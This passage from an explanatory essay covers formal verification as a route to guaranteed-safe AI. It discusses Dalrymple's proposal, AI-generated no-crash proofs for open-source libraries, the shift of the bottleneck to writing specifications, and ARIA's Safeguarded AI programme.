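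Even within a single application, some guarantees are much harder to obtain than others. Dalrymple and colleagues say that building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs no complex specification. The specification can be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof concerns only the machine. They also describe a more ambitious system that would accept a sequence only if its risk of harmful use stayed below a set bound. That system needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so all of Dickson's objections apply to it. The list-based machine avoids most of them, but it would make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

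Partial guarantees include remote kill switches, verified sensors, and chips that work only in a permitted location. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that securing only the properties people can define formally would substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. This argument supports the claim that partial guarantees help, as long as nobody mistakes a guarantee about the machine for one about everything people do with it.

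Probabilistic guarantees can help for a similar reason. A bound of 59 percent for a year would be useless as a promise of safety, but the developers would learn from it that their model was too unreliable for a year of unsupervised use.

### Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The narrower aim has become much more practical since 2024. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

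The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test contains short code that passes the input to the library. The researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report on the work. While a fuzz test shows that the library did not crash on the inputs tried, Claude had to prove that it would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

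EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 fuzz-test entry points, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs run to about 180 million lines in the language of the proof checker Rocq. People don't have to read these lines because Rocq checks them, but they still need to read the specifications and the description of the computer on which the proofs rely.

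OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. Others were errors in the programs' logic. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

This is some of the best evidence that attempting a proof reveals errors, because the fuzz tests and the proofs examined the same code for the same kind of failure. But Anthropic also says that AI can now easily find bugs in most software, so Claude might have found many of these without trying to prove anything. A fair test would give the same model the same computing time to look for bugs without attempting proofs. The blockchain developer Category reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that verification exposed bugs a leading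 AI model had overlooked, but that is one company's experience with its own software.

The guarantees cover only the chosen entry points and inputs up to the maximum size, so a program that calls the library in another way may still crash it. They also apply only to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design far less common than x86. A compiler produces different machine code for each design, so the proofs do not carry over directly to x86. But progress on x86 has been quick. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, and believes it is the first to be published.

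A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. A library that returned an empty result for every file would satisfy a no-crash property if it exited normally. Anthropic's researchers went further with zlib, a compression method, using Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version conforms to a published standard. This was possible because the standard already defined the correct behaviour.

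### Why cheaper proofs make the specification harder to get right

Suppose a team needs 2 weeks to write a specification and 50 weeks to prove that its program meets it, so the specification takes about 4 percent of the time. If AI reduces the proof to one week, the specification takes two thirds. The team can also attempt many more proofs, and somebody has to decide what each one should prove. The company Category reports that in July 2025, a proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees took four person-weeks by hand. It would now expect AI agents to do more than 95 percent of that work.

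Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if clients believe this, but the conclusion follows from the arithmetic. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's Claude Code, had a Claude model translate software into the formal language Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and that the translation exposed assumptions, but say such a run does not show that the code is correct. The earlier results support this caution, since some specifications written by language models simply repeated the faulty code.

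Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people used to ask how to prove a given statement, but now ask what they can prove about a program. Keles is optimistic about verification but warns that "formally verified" means many different things. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives one reason, which is that there is a substantial difficulty at each step from the properties people want to the real world. The speaker's testing library, Hypothesis, skips the specification and tests programs directly against properties.

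Anthropic's researchers worked around the bottleneck by using properties that programmers had already written into their fuzz tests. This works for a property like "this library does not crash", which is easy to state and which nearly everyone wants. No comparable collection of tests exists for harmful advice, and people disagree about what should count as a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help here too, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, but someone would still have to choose between the specifications.

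### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple's proposal also has public funding. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the programme's 2026 call for projects that use AI and formal methods for cybersecurity. Teams would build security-critical software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker catches an invalid proof even if an AI wrote it.

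In Keystone, one of the funded projects, researchers at Imperial College London, the Swiss university EPFL and elsewhere plan to build verified software for running language models for many customers at once. An attacker who crashed such software might cut off businesses and public services that depend on it. Customers' requests also share processors, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another.

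The call is closer to Anthropic's work on libraries than to a guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world, though one call does not show that the programme has abandoned its wider aim. Keystone's researchers can specify that the server stays available and keeps customers isolated from one another, and they have a realistic chance of proving both, but the language model running on that server could still give a patient dangerous advice.
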